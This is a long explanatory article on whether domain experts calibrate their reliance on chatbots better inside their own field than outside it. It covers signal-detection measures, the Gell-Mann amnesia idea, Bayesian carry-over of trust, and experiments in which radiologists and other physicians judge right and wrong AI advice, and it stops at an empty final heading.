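# Domain Expertise and Reliance on Chatbots Inside and Outside One's Own Field

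## What the question is and how reliance is measured

A chatbot is a program built on a large language model that answers questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. Suppose a lawyer asks one when a breach of contract entitles the other side to end the agreement. She knows this area, so she will probably notice if the reply gives the wrong legal test. She then asks the same chatbot whether her father can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner. The reply sounds just as confident, but she doesn't have the medical knowledge to check it.

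A home field is a subject in which a person has training or measured knowledge. For a lawyer, contract law is a home field and pharmacology is an outside field. The first question is whether expertise improves reliance in the home field, so that a lawyer is better than other people at telling right legal answers from wrong ones. The second is whether that improvement carries over when she asks about other subjects. Knowledge of contracts cannot expose a mistake about blood thinners, so whatever carries over has to be more general, such as a belief about how often chatbots err or a habit of looking things up.

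When she turns to the drug question, she might judge the chatbot afresh, based on what she knows of its record on medicine or, if she knows nothing, on her default trust in a fluent source. The writer Michael Crichton's "Gell-Mann amnesia" describes this kind of fresh judgement, in which a reader spots the errors in press coverage of his own subject and then believes the next page. She might instead carry over scepticism because she caught the chatbot making legal mistakes, or trust because it did well on contracts. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) opens with a student who lets an AI system fix the grammar of an essay and then trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city.

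The lawyer might also carry over her self-confidence. Because she is good at finding errors in law, she may feel able to find them in medicine, and may even claim knowledge she lacks, which psychologists call overclaiming. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that expert judgement becomes systematically less reliable when experts cross the boundaries of their field. It relies partly on Philip Tetlock's twenty-year study of political and economic forecasters, which found that their predictions barely beat chance and that the more famous forecasters did worse than the less famous ones. This evidence is indirect at best, because Tetlock's experts were making forecasts, often about their own subjects, while the lawyer is checking a chatbot's answer about medicine.

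Whether it is a mistake to carry trust in a chatbot from one field to another depends on the chatbot. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of how reliably language models answer questions in six fields, found that no model led in all six. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law and Grok 4 in health. Newer models have since replaced both, but the result is a reason to be cautious when a lawyer infers from a chatbot's good legal answers that its medical answers are also good.

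### Trust, reliance and calibration

Relying on a chatbot means acting on its output, whether or not the person says she trusts it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later research builds on, describes trust as an attitude that guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A survey in which professionals rate their trust in chatbots therefore does not show what they do with the answers.

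Biswas and colleagues also distinguish delegation, where the user accepts the system's output, from consultation, where she asks for information or ideas but makes the decision herself. The lawyer has consulted the chatbot if she reads the reply about ibuprofen and then calls a pharmacist, but she has relied on it if she simply gives her father the tablet.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how often the system is right on the task. Lee and See called trust that exceeds a system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also described resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, and functional specificity, which is whether trust attaches to each function of a system separately or to the system as a whole. Law and medicine are in effect different functions of a chatbot, and a lawyer with low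 functional specificity trusts it equally in both.

A user can be well calibrated on average without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and she accepts 90% of its answers at random, her acceptance rate matches its accuracy, but she also accepts 90% of its mistakes.

### The formulas

Over-reliance and under-reliance are the two ways to go wrong:

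Over-reliance = P(accept | wrong)

Under-reliance = P(reject | right)

The vertical bar means "given that", so over-reliance is the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that the user accepts. A user can easily eliminate either error by making more of the other. For example, a user who rejects everything never over-relies, but also rejects every right answer. An expert should have discrimination, the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and measuring it requires both rates.

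Signal detection theory does this. Psychologists use it to separate how well someone can hear a faint tone from how readily she says that she heard one. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it for studying how people detect the errors of AI systems, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied it to the acceptance of AI advice. Accepting a right answer counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. Discrimination is then

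d′ = z(P(accept | right)) − z(P(accept | wrong))

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.3) about −0.52. A user who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero. The general readiness to accept is the response criterion,

c = −½ [z(P(accept | right)) + z(P(accept | wrong))]

A negative c means the user leans towards accepting, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting, regardless of the answer's quality. Langer and colleagues treat the error as the signal, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. Both formulas assume that the user's impressions of right and wrong answers vary by the same amount.

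Some invented figures show why the two quantities need separating.

| User | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert in the home field | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| The same expert outside it | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| A more suspicious non-expert | 70% | 41% | 0.75 | −0.15 |

The expert's under-reliance is 10% in both fields, but outside her own field her over-reliance rises from 30% to 70% and her d′ falls by more than half. The suspicious non-expert accepts 41% of wrong answers, far fewer than the expert does outside her field, but his d′ is practically the same as hers there. His lower over-reliance therefore doesn't mean he is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. He rejects more answers of both kinds, including 30% of the right ones.

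Whether the expert or the non-expert does better depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If 80% of its answers in the outside field are right, the expert makes the correct call 78% of the time and the non-expert 68%. If only half are right, the expert makes the correct call 60% of the time and the non-expert 64.5%. The two do equally well when the chatbot is about 59% accurate. Scepticism carried over from the home field can therefore help or harm even when discrimination does not change, so a drop in acceptance alone does not show that anyone became a better judge.

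### Agreement is not reliance

A pharmacist who already knows that two drugs interact badly will agree with a chatbot that says so, but without relying on it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticizes simple agreement rates for this reason and describes two alternatives. The switch fraction is how often people abandon their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's. Both measures require a first answer, so researchers commonly have people answer alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used a procedure of this kind.

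Two further measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, take account of whether the person or the AI was right. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. If a task has only two possible answers, relative AI reliance is a hit rate and relative self-reliance is one minus a false-alarm rate, both calculated only over cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

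Berger and colleagues computed their rates in this restricted way across ten datasets, which included skin-cancer images, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes and news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. Using the formulas, those averages give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, which means that people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and markedly reluctant to change their minds. Most of the systems were classifiers that output a label or a probability, so the figures may not hold for a chatbot that argues for its answer in paragraphs.

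Restricting the measure to disagreements hides some of the benefit of expertise. For example, if an AI gives 100 wrong answers on a task with two options, an expert working unaided might get 80 of those cases right and a novice 50. If each yields to the AI in 20% of disagreements, the expert ends up with 36 wrong answers (the 20 she would have missed anyway and the 16 on which she yielded) and the novice with 60. Both have a false-alarm rate under disagreement of 20%, so the measure does not reflect the 24 errors that the expert's knowledge prevented.

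Researchers disagree about whether to count shared mistakes as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice, even if the person began with the same mistake, and a newer "appropriateness" view, which excludes those cases. The plain formula P(accept | wrong) includes them, which seems right for the lawyer's problem because she may have no view about ibuprofen and blood thinners before she asks. A two-step experiment would require her to guess first and would then record her guess as a judgement.

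### Who counts as an expert

Experiments identify experts by credentials, experience, or tested performance, and these measures need not agree. One of the colonoscopy datasets that Berger and colleagues used came from endoscopists with at least five years of practice, and another came from endoscopists who had performed fewer than 500 procedures. In five of their datasets, Berger and colleagues instead sorted participants into thirds by their accuracy without AI. The best third also did best with AI advice, but they found no systematic difference between high and low performers in discrimination or response criterion. This is weaker evidence against the value of expertise than it may seem, because the rates covered only disagreements and even the lowest-scoring dermatologists were specialists in the field.

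The remaining method is to ask people how much they know. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of personal-finance decisions with AI advice. They classed the top 30% on a short self-rating scale as experts, without claiming that these people held any qualification. Among participants who received advice on every decision, the self-rated experts switched to the AI's recommendation 38.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the rest. This gap in acceptance is large, but it doesn't show whether the experts were better at telling good advice from bad, because the AI only recommended sound options. Under-reliance is also an imprecise label for the experts' refusals, because each problem had two good options and the AI sometimes recommended one to a person who had already chosen the other, who could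 then refuse the advice without ending up worse off.

Domain expertise is also distinct from AI literacy, the knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, describes subject specialists who struggled with AI concepts while helping to design criteria for evaluating a system. They began to grasp the role of an "LLM-as-a-judge", a language model that scores outputs, only after seeing sample scores with the judge's explanations. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about drugs can't rely on her knowledge of contract law, but she can still use her understanding that chatbots can invent plausible details. If a study finds that experts are careful outside their field, researchers therefore need to determine whether it measured domain expertise or AI literacy.

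Much of the research on reliance has not involved experts. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers, and that many used tasks unrelated to what the participants knew.

### A design that would answer the question

A crossover experiment would directly test whether the benefit of expertise carries over to other fields. Researchers would recruit two groups of experts, say lawyers and pharmacists, and have everyone judge the same answers from the same chatbot. Half the answers would concern contract law and half drug interactions, and each half would mix right and wrong answers in known proportions. This would give four values of d′, one for each group in each field. If expertise improves reliance in one's own field, each group will have a higher d′ than the other in its own field.

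Both groups have to see the same items. If researchers only compared lawyers' performance on law with their performance on drugs, a lower d′ on drugs might mean that the errors there were subtler. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) suggests how much the choice of questions can matter, though it used language models in place of human users. Qwen 72B relied on a mathematics agent 53.6 percentage points more than on a law agent when the questions changed along with the agent's label. When the questions were matched and only the label changed, the gap was 21.1 points. Mistral Small's gap fell from 9.8 points to almost nothing.

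To test whether trust or scepticism carries over from one field to the other, researchers would also vary the order of the questions, with half of the lawyers starting with law and half with drugs. They would vary the share of wrong legal answers from one lawyer to the next. Lawyers who had just caught a run of legal errors might then accept fewer drug answers than lawyers who began with drugs. This would appear as a higher c and indicate that scepticism had carried over. A lower c after a run of good legal answers would indicate that trust had carried over, while no difference would suggest that the lawyers judged the drug answers afresh. In each case, d′ on the drug questions would show whether the lawyers had become better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and ratings of confidence in their own verdicts would identify those who wrongly felt able to judge. A comparison group with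 a similar level of education but no training in either subject would show whether lawyers handle drug answers differently from other people. Participants should not be told after each decision whether the chatbot was correct, since the lawyers would then learn about its medical accuracy from the experimenter.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used this full design. Wolczynski and colleagues included no wrong answers in their experiment, Berger and colleagues did not test the same people in a second field, and Biswas and colleagues moved people between tasks but did not recruit specialists in any of them.

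## What theory predicts about trust inside and outside one's field

### Gell-Mann amnesia

The best-known claim about trust across fields comes from a speech on speculation in the media. Crichton (2002) described a reader who opens a newspaper to an article on a subject he knows well (physics for Murray Gell-Mann, show business for Crichton himself). The reader sees that the journalist misunderstood the facts, sometimes so badly that the article reverses cause and effect. He then turns to the foreign news and reads it as if it were more accurate. Crichton contrasted this with ordinary life, where people soon discount someone who keeps lying to them, and with the legal maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (untruthful in one part, untruthful in all), and concluded that amnesia was "the only possible explanation" for the behavior.

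Crichton had no evidence for this, and he said at the start that he would give his views without factual support. He also admitted using Gell-Mann's name to make the effect sound more important. His anecdote combines two claims: that experts find press coverage of their own field badly wrong, and that they trust the rest of the paper anyway.

*Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?*, a LessWrong forum post by a biomedical researcher with a doctorate in geometry, questions whether news coverage is as bad as the effect implies. The researcher had found good newspapers accurate on both subjects, and suspects that experts treat small slips as proof that a journalist understood nothing. The studies collected in the post have mixed results. One from 2004 found that most newspaper articles conveyed the results of scientific papers accurately, while in one from 2015 scientists reported most kinds of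 inaccuracy at rates of about 30–35%. All of them measured the quality of press coverage, and none tested whether experts believe coverage of subjects outside their field.

Writers who apply the idea to chatbots don't test it either. In a March 2026 blog post, Rupert calls the AI version "pretty well documented" but supports this only with a definition of the term. Nielsen, in *The “A” in “AI” Stands For Amnesia* (2025), cites Wikipedia and Crichton, and rewrites Crichton's passage so that a user sees errors in one answer, starts a new chat and trusts the next. His version leaves out the change of subject, so it describes trusting a chatbot again after errors, whatever the subject. King (2025), in *AI and the Gell-Mann amnesia effect*, offers his own experience as an illustration. As a professional evaluator, he always has to correct AI drafts on his own topics. But when he asked Perplexity,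 an AI search tool, which gluten-free flour to use in a fish batter, he took its suggestion of white rice flour at face value.

Other people react in the opposite way. In *‘디스킬 제너레이션’이 온다*, a Korean newspaper column from April 2026, Kim describes asking Google's Gemini 3 in three separate chats what the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's most important contribution to AI research was. Kim, who has studied Deleuze for more than thirty years, got three different answers and considered them all wrong, because Deleuze was critical of attempts to build an artificial brain. He concluded that people should not ask AI for knowledge at all. A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of how users react when chatbots make things up, reported never trusting ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially in areas they knew nothing about.

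These anecdotes show that both reactions occur, but not which is more common. Even if experts trust chatbots more outside their own field, amnesia is only one of several possible explanations.

### Trust in the system and confidence in oneself

An older theory predicts more reliance outside one's field without any forgetting. It comes from research on factory automation in the early 1990s by John Lee and Neville Moray, including Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation that Moray supervised. In their model, an operator compares her trust in the automatic controller, T, with her confidence in doing the job by hand, S. She tends to leave the job to the machine if

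T − S > 0

and to take over if the difference is negative. In practice the response is gradual, and operators are slow to change what they are already doing. Lee and See report that an equation which followed these attitudes over time accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance.

Suppose the lawyer thinks the chatbot has a 0.80 chance of being right on any subject. She puts her own chance at 0.90 on a contract question and 0.30 on a drug question, so T − S is −0.10 inside her field and +0.50 outside it. She answers the contract question herself and relies on the chatbot for the drug question, although her opinion of the chatbot is the same in both cases. If her estimates are accurate, she chooses the answer more likely to be right each time. To show amnesia, a researcher would therefore have to find that her trust in the chatbot rose outside her field, since greater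 reliance alone is not evidence of it.

The closest parallel in Lee and See is a study of a car navigation aid. The aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The simple comparison of T and S explains why the confident drivers relied less on the aid, but not why they trusted it less. They may have recognised wrong turns more easily in streets they knew.

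S stands for how confident a person feels, which may differ from how good she is. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people were more confident in themselves than in an automatic system modelled on their own behaviour that performed exactly as well. An expert with the same bias would reject some good answers in her own field, so the theory predicts a risk of under-reliance inside it as well as over-reliance outside.

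Chatbot users also have options that the factory operators lacked. An operator had to run the plant either by hand or by machine, whereas the lawyer can call a pharmacist or leave the question unanswered. But people may not use these options. HotNews.ro's *Chatboturile AI au un efect periculos, dar pe care nici nu-l realizăm*, a Romanian news report of July 2026, describes five experiments with more than 3,000 people by researchers in Italy and France. The researchers asked about obscure visual details in films, such as the colour of the kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always say they didn't know. Some participants had access to a chatbot, which the researchers had chosen because it was nearly always wrong. Only 3% of them said they didn't know, compared with 44% of those without a chatbot. Those with access were a third as accurate as those without, and about twice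 as confident.

People who have no answer of their own may compare the chatbot's reply with having no answer at all, which would make almost any reply look good. But the participants were not experts being tested outside their field, and a wrong answer about a film harms nobody. They might have been more willing to admit ignorance if the question had been about a drug.

### Errors that nobody sees

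Trust itself can differ between fields even if the user remembers every mistake she has caught. She learns a chatbot's record from the errors she notices, and an error that she misses looks to her like a success. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, h the share of those errors that she notices, and f the share of right answers that she wrongly marks as errors. The accuracy she sees is then

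seen accuracy = 1 − e·h − (1 − e)·f

In the invented figures below, the chatbot gives 100 answers in each field and is equally accurate in both, and the lawyer never marks a right answer as wrong.

| | Home field | Outside field |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of errors she notices | 80% | 15% |
| Errors she notices | 16 | 3 |
| Accuracy she sees | 84% | 97% |
| Share of the answers she lets through that are right | 95% | 82% |

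The lawyer concludes that the chatbot is 13 points better at medicine than at law. She would still think it better at medicine even if it were far worse. If 40 of its 100 drug answers were wrong, she would notice six of the errors and estimate its accuracy at 94%.

The last row of the table shows how much she should trust an answer that has passed her check. In law she accepts 84 answers, and 80 of them are right. On questions about drugs she accepts 97, and again 80 are right. An answer she accepts is therefore more reliable in law, but her impression of the chatbot's record suggests the opposite.

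People can also be much better at noticing errors in some parts of their own field than in others. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, asked Claude to summarise a paper and got back the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops on environmental change and had not looked at memory. He says he caught the error only because he had written the paper himself. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) argues that scientists understand a narrow area deeply and depend on reputation for most of what lies outside it. Its examples are two topics in physics, the fine-structure constant and the detection of gravitational waves. It argues that anyone from outside these specialities who didn't know where a misleading answer came from would have no reason to reject it. If so, a physicist could notice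 far fewer errors in other areas of physics than in her own speciality, and a degree is a poor guide to where her home field ends.

One early study suggests that users can be poor at spotting a chatbot's mistakes, though other experiments have measured this more directly. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions across 25 academic subjects and let them revise their answers after seeing advice from a GPT model. Whether the advice was correct made no significant difference to how much weight the students gave it. Today's models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are not necessarily easier to spot.

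Noticing errors also takes attention, and people who know that chatbots make things up can still miss it when they do. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a reporter covering AI who lost his job after publishing quotes that AI had made up. Lee and See add that operators may monitor a machine less often when they trust it highly, so their trust keeps growing despite occasional faults. The lawyer could fall into the same cycle with drug questions, seeing few errors, checking less, and then seeing even fewer. If her detection rate fell from 15% to 5%, the chatbot's apparent accuracy would rise to 99%.

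Experts can also make the opposite mistake in their own field, by rejecting right answers. If the lawyer rejects 10% of the right legal answers because they simplify a point or use the wrong term, she will judge the chatbot to be 76% accurate when it is actually 80% accurate. The LessWrong post makes the same complaint about how experts judge newspapers. This mistake would widen the gap between her impressions of the two fields.

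The lawyer could correct for this if she knew how many errors she missed. If she knew that she noticed only 15% of drug errors, she would divide the three she had found by 0.15 and get the true figure, 20. But she can't know her detection rate unless someone tells her what she missed, and if she believed that she noticed half, she would estimate six errors in 100. She does know that she has never studied pharmacology, and should realise that a clean record in that subject means little, so unseen errors can explain why she trusts the chatbot more on drugs but do not fully justify it.

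### How much should carry over

The lawyer may learn more about the chatbot's medical answers from her experience with its legal answers than from the medical answers she has seen. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much that experience should change her view of the medical answers.

A Beta distribution represents a belief about an unknown proportion, such as a chatbot's accuracy, using two numbers that act as counts of right and wrong answers. Suppose the lawyer starts with Beta(17, 3) for both fields, as if she had seen 17 right answers and 3 wrong ones. She then expects the chatbot's accuracy to be 17/20, or 0.85, in each field. She asks ten legal questions, checks every reply, and finds six right and four wrong. Adding these to the counts gives Beta(23, 7), which lowers the accuracy she expects in law to 23/30, or about 0.77.

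Her expectation for medicine depends on how much of this fall she carries over. If w is the share that carries over, then

expected accuracy in medicine = 0.85 − w × (0.85 − 0.77)

| Carry-over weight w | Expected accuracy in medicine |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.77 |

These figures are also illustrations. A weight of 0 means she judges medicine afresh, as Crichton's reader does with the foreign news, and a weight of 1 means she lowers her expectation for medicine as much as for law. Kim went further and ruled out AI as a source of knowledge altogether after it gave a wrong answer to one philosophical question.

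The right weight depends on how strongly accuracy is correlated across fields. If a chatbot that does worse than expected in law usually does worse than expected in medicine by the same amount, w should be close to 1. If she can infer nothing about its accuracy in medicine from its performance in law, w should be 0, and she can reasonably judge medicine afresh. When she starts out equally uncertain about its accuracy in both fields and the relationship between the two is linear, w equals the correlation coefficient.

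Nobody can directly observe that coefficient for a newspaper or a chatbot, but there are reasons to expect it to be higher for chatbots. Different reporters usually write the science page and the foreign news, while a single language model typically answers questions on both law and medicine. However, a model may have learned from much better material on one subject than on the other, and the *AA-Omniscience* results suggest the correlation is not perfect.

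The factory research shows that people can keep their trust in one machine separate from their trust in another. According to Lee and See, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar but independent controllers. That was sensible, because a fault in one pump controller is weak evidence of a fault in the next. A lawyer would have less reason to judge a chatbot's answers on contract law and pharmacology separately, because the same system produces both.

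Whether an error in one's own field predicts errors in other fields also depends on the kind of error. When Claude gave Illingworth a percentage that appeared nowhere in his paper, the mistake had no obvious connection with poetry or climate research, so a user who sees this happen should expect invented figures in summaries of medical papers too. Kim's question was unusual because, as he says, there is almost no published research on Deleuze and AI. A wrong answer to it is weak evidence that a chatbot will be wrong about a drug interaction that many textbooks cover. Kim also found that the answer changed with every new chat. That finding is more general, and a user can repeat the test in a subject she knows nothing about by asking the same question in several new chats.

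Even a rational user may barely change her mind about a chatbot after catching a mistake. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 49% of participants said their trust had not changed after they experienced hallucinations, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Those whose trust did not change may still have taken the mistakes into account. If a user's belief about a chatbot's accuracy is Beta(17, 3), one wrong answer lowers the accuracy she expects from 0.85 to 0.81. For a user with ten times as much experience and the same starting expectation, Beta(170, 30), it stays at 0.85 after rounding. People who already expected chatbots to make things up also learn little from one more example.

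Nor does carry-over always change what people do. The lawyer who gives herself a 0.30 chance on a drug question will prefer the chatbot's answer to her own whether she puts its accuracy at 0.77 or 0.85. Her scepticism matters when she decides whether to check. If a check would always catch the mistake, it is worth making when

cost of checking < (1 − expected accuracy) × harm from a wrong answer

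With no carry-over, she should check the advice when the burden of checking is less than 15% of the harm a mistake would do. With full carry-over, the threshold rises to 23%. At either threshold, it is worth calling the pharmacist about her father's blood thinner, but King's fish batter did not warrant a call. He could test that advice by eating the fish, which was crispy but a little bland.

### When it is reasonable to discount errors at home

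Crichton thought it irrational to trust the rest of a newspaper after finding errors in one article. For chatbots this is too strict, partly because experts tend to ask harder questions in their own field. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of routine questions and 60% of specialist questions correctly, in both law and medicine. If eight in ten of a lawyer's legal questions are specialist ones, the chatbot will answer 67% of her legal questions correctly. If only one in ten of her medical questions is specialist, it will answer 91.5% of her medical questions correctly. She would be right to trust it more on medicine than on law.

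The chatbot may also be better in the other field. Suppose the lawyer has good reason to start with an expectation of 0.90 for medicine. If she lowers it by half as much as her expectation for law fell after her bad experience with legal questions, she arrives at about 0.86, still well above her 0.77 for law. A commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar point about the press, suggesting that heavily popularised subjects such as psychology attract more inaccurate writing than circadian biology, the study of the body's daily rhythms.

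These arguments work only if the outside questions are actually easier or the chatbot is actually better at them. The lawyer's failure to notice medical errors doesn't establish either, since she would miss most of them anyway. She also can't assume that a question is routine just because she knows little about the subject. Whether her father can safely take ibuprofen may depend on his other medicines and his medical history. If that makes it a specialist question, the chatbot's accuracy in the example is 60%, lower than the 67% she saw in law.

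The lawyer's experience with a chatbot in her own field may even lead her to overestimate it. *Co-Construction Blindness and Asymmetric Epistemic Vulnerability in Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that users mistake a chatbot's output for an independent assessment, when their own inputs and history have helped to shape it. On this view, the lawyer is partly responsible for the chatbot's success in law. She knows which clause to quote and which facts matter, but when she asks about drugs she may leave out a detail that changes the answer. The paper presents no experiment measuring the size of this effect. If it is large, experts should sometimes expect worse answers outside their field than within it.

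An experiment could separate forgetting from these other explanations. Researchers could have lawyers find errors in a chatbot's legal answers, then remind half of them of those errors just before they judged its answers about drugs. The reminder should lower their trust if they had forgotten the errors, but make little difference if they remembered them and considered them irrelevant to medicine. To test for unseen errors, the researchers could then show the lawyers which wrong answers about drugs they had accepted and ask them to rate the chatbot again. Lawyers who had concluded that the answers were accurate because they saw no errors should lower their ratings sharply.

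## Experiments with medical specialists and non-specialists

An emergency physician who reads a chest X-ray at night, with no radiologist on duty, is working at the edge of her training. Several research teams have recreated this situation by giving radiologists and other physicians the same images and the same advice. Their experiments resemble the case of the lawyer with a question about drugs, but most used aids built for a single diagnostic task, or imitations of such aids, rather than chatbots.

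### Rating wrong advice and resisting it

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short history and advice that proposed findings and a diagnosis. The advice was wrong for two patients, chosen at random, and right for the other six. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the others read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Human experts had written all of it, so comparing the two groups tested what physicians think of AI, not the quality of any AI system.

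On a seven-point scale, radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 point lower than right advice, while the other physicians rated it 0.40 points lower. Radiologists also rated advice about half a point higher when it was labeled as written by a human. The label made no significant difference to the other physicians' ratings.

The radiologists' lower opinion of AI advice did not make them any better at resisting its mistakes. Their diagnostic accuracy was 40.10 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' was 37.53 points lower. The label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group.

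The two similar drops seem to suggest that expertise gave no protection, but they cannot show this. Gaube and colleagues scored a diagnosis as correct if the physician agreed with right advice or disagreed with wrong advice. Accuracy was therefore P(accept | right) for right advice and 1 − P(accept | wrong) for wrong advice, which makes the difference between them

drop in accuracy = P(accept | right) + P(accept | wrong) − 1

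The drop gets bigger when physicians accept more correct advice or more incorrect advice, so two groups can have the same drop even if one is far better at telling the two apart.

The individual results show how often each group accepted wrong advice. Of the 138 radiologists, 38 followed both pieces of wrong advice, 39 rejected both, and the other 61 followed one. As a group, the radiologists accepted 137 of 276 pieces of wrong advice, or 50%. The other physicians accepted 62%, with 53 following both pieces and 22 rejecting both. Entering these rates in the formula gives the share of right advice that each group accepted, which makes it possible to calculate d′ and c.

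| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in rating when advice was wrong | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Followed both pieces of wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both pieces of wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Accepted wrong advice (calculated) | 50% | 62% |
| Accepted right advice (calculated) | 90% | 75% |
| d′ (calculated) | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| c (calculated) | −0.6 | −0.5 |

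Both groups tended to agree with the advice, and to a similar degree, but the radiologists were much better at telling right advice from wrong. Even so, they accepted half of the wrong advice in their own field.

No group worked without advice, so nobody knows how many of these mistakes the physicians would have made anyway. The scoring counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician proposed a different wrong diagnosis. The exercise took place online, lasted 10 to 15 minutes and put no real patient at risk, which may have made people less careful.

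Other clinicians also accept advice they rate poorly. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

### Experience within one specialty

Experience also matters within a specialty. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

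| Readers | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even very experienced readers gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would have seen little difference between more and less experienced readers.

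*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the diagnosis of middle-ear infections. The supposed AI was right 86% of the time. Medical students followed it most often when it was wrong, and the least experienced physicians did so second most often. The students were also the most likely to reject it when it was right. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate.

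### Arrows on the X-ray

If non-specialists have trouble checking a diagnosis, showing them where to look might help. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave the X-rays from the earlier experiment to 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists. This time all the advice was right, and in half the cases arrows on the image marked the area the diagnosis was based on.

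The arrows raised non-specialists' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points and radiologists' by 3.41, though the radiologists' gain was not statistically significant. The difference between the two gains is small and the researchers recruited fewer physicians than planned, so it is unclear whether non-specialists benefited more. Radiologists also had little room to improve, as they were right 94.61% of the time with arrows and an AI label. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help them considerably too. Non-specialists with arrows and an AI label were right 86.84% of the time, almost as often as radiologists who had advice labeled as human and no arrows (88.00%).

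Because all the advice was right, a physician who always agreed with it got every case right. The experiment therefore shows that arrows made non-specialists accept more right advice, but non-specialists might also accept more wrong advice if an arrow points at something plausible. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster and Mahmood, 2024) gives some reason to worry about this. It compared explanations that highlight part of an X-ray with more general explanations. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* gives the sample as 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Both radiologists and non-radiologists placed more of what the researchers call "simple trust" in the highlighted images, whether or not the advice was correct.

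The two X-ray experiments by Gaube and colleagues also suggest that physicians who have seen an AI make mistakes may think less of its correct advice, but not do the same with a colleague. In 2021, when two of the eight pieces of advice were wrong, physicians gave correct AI advice an average rating of 4.96. In 2023, when none was wrong, the average was 5.28. Ratings of correct advice attributed to a human hardly differed (5.28 and 5.26). The comparison is between two samples recruited two years apart, and because all the advice concerned chest X-rays, it can't show whether the lower opinion would extend to another field.

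### Experts who were easier to mislead

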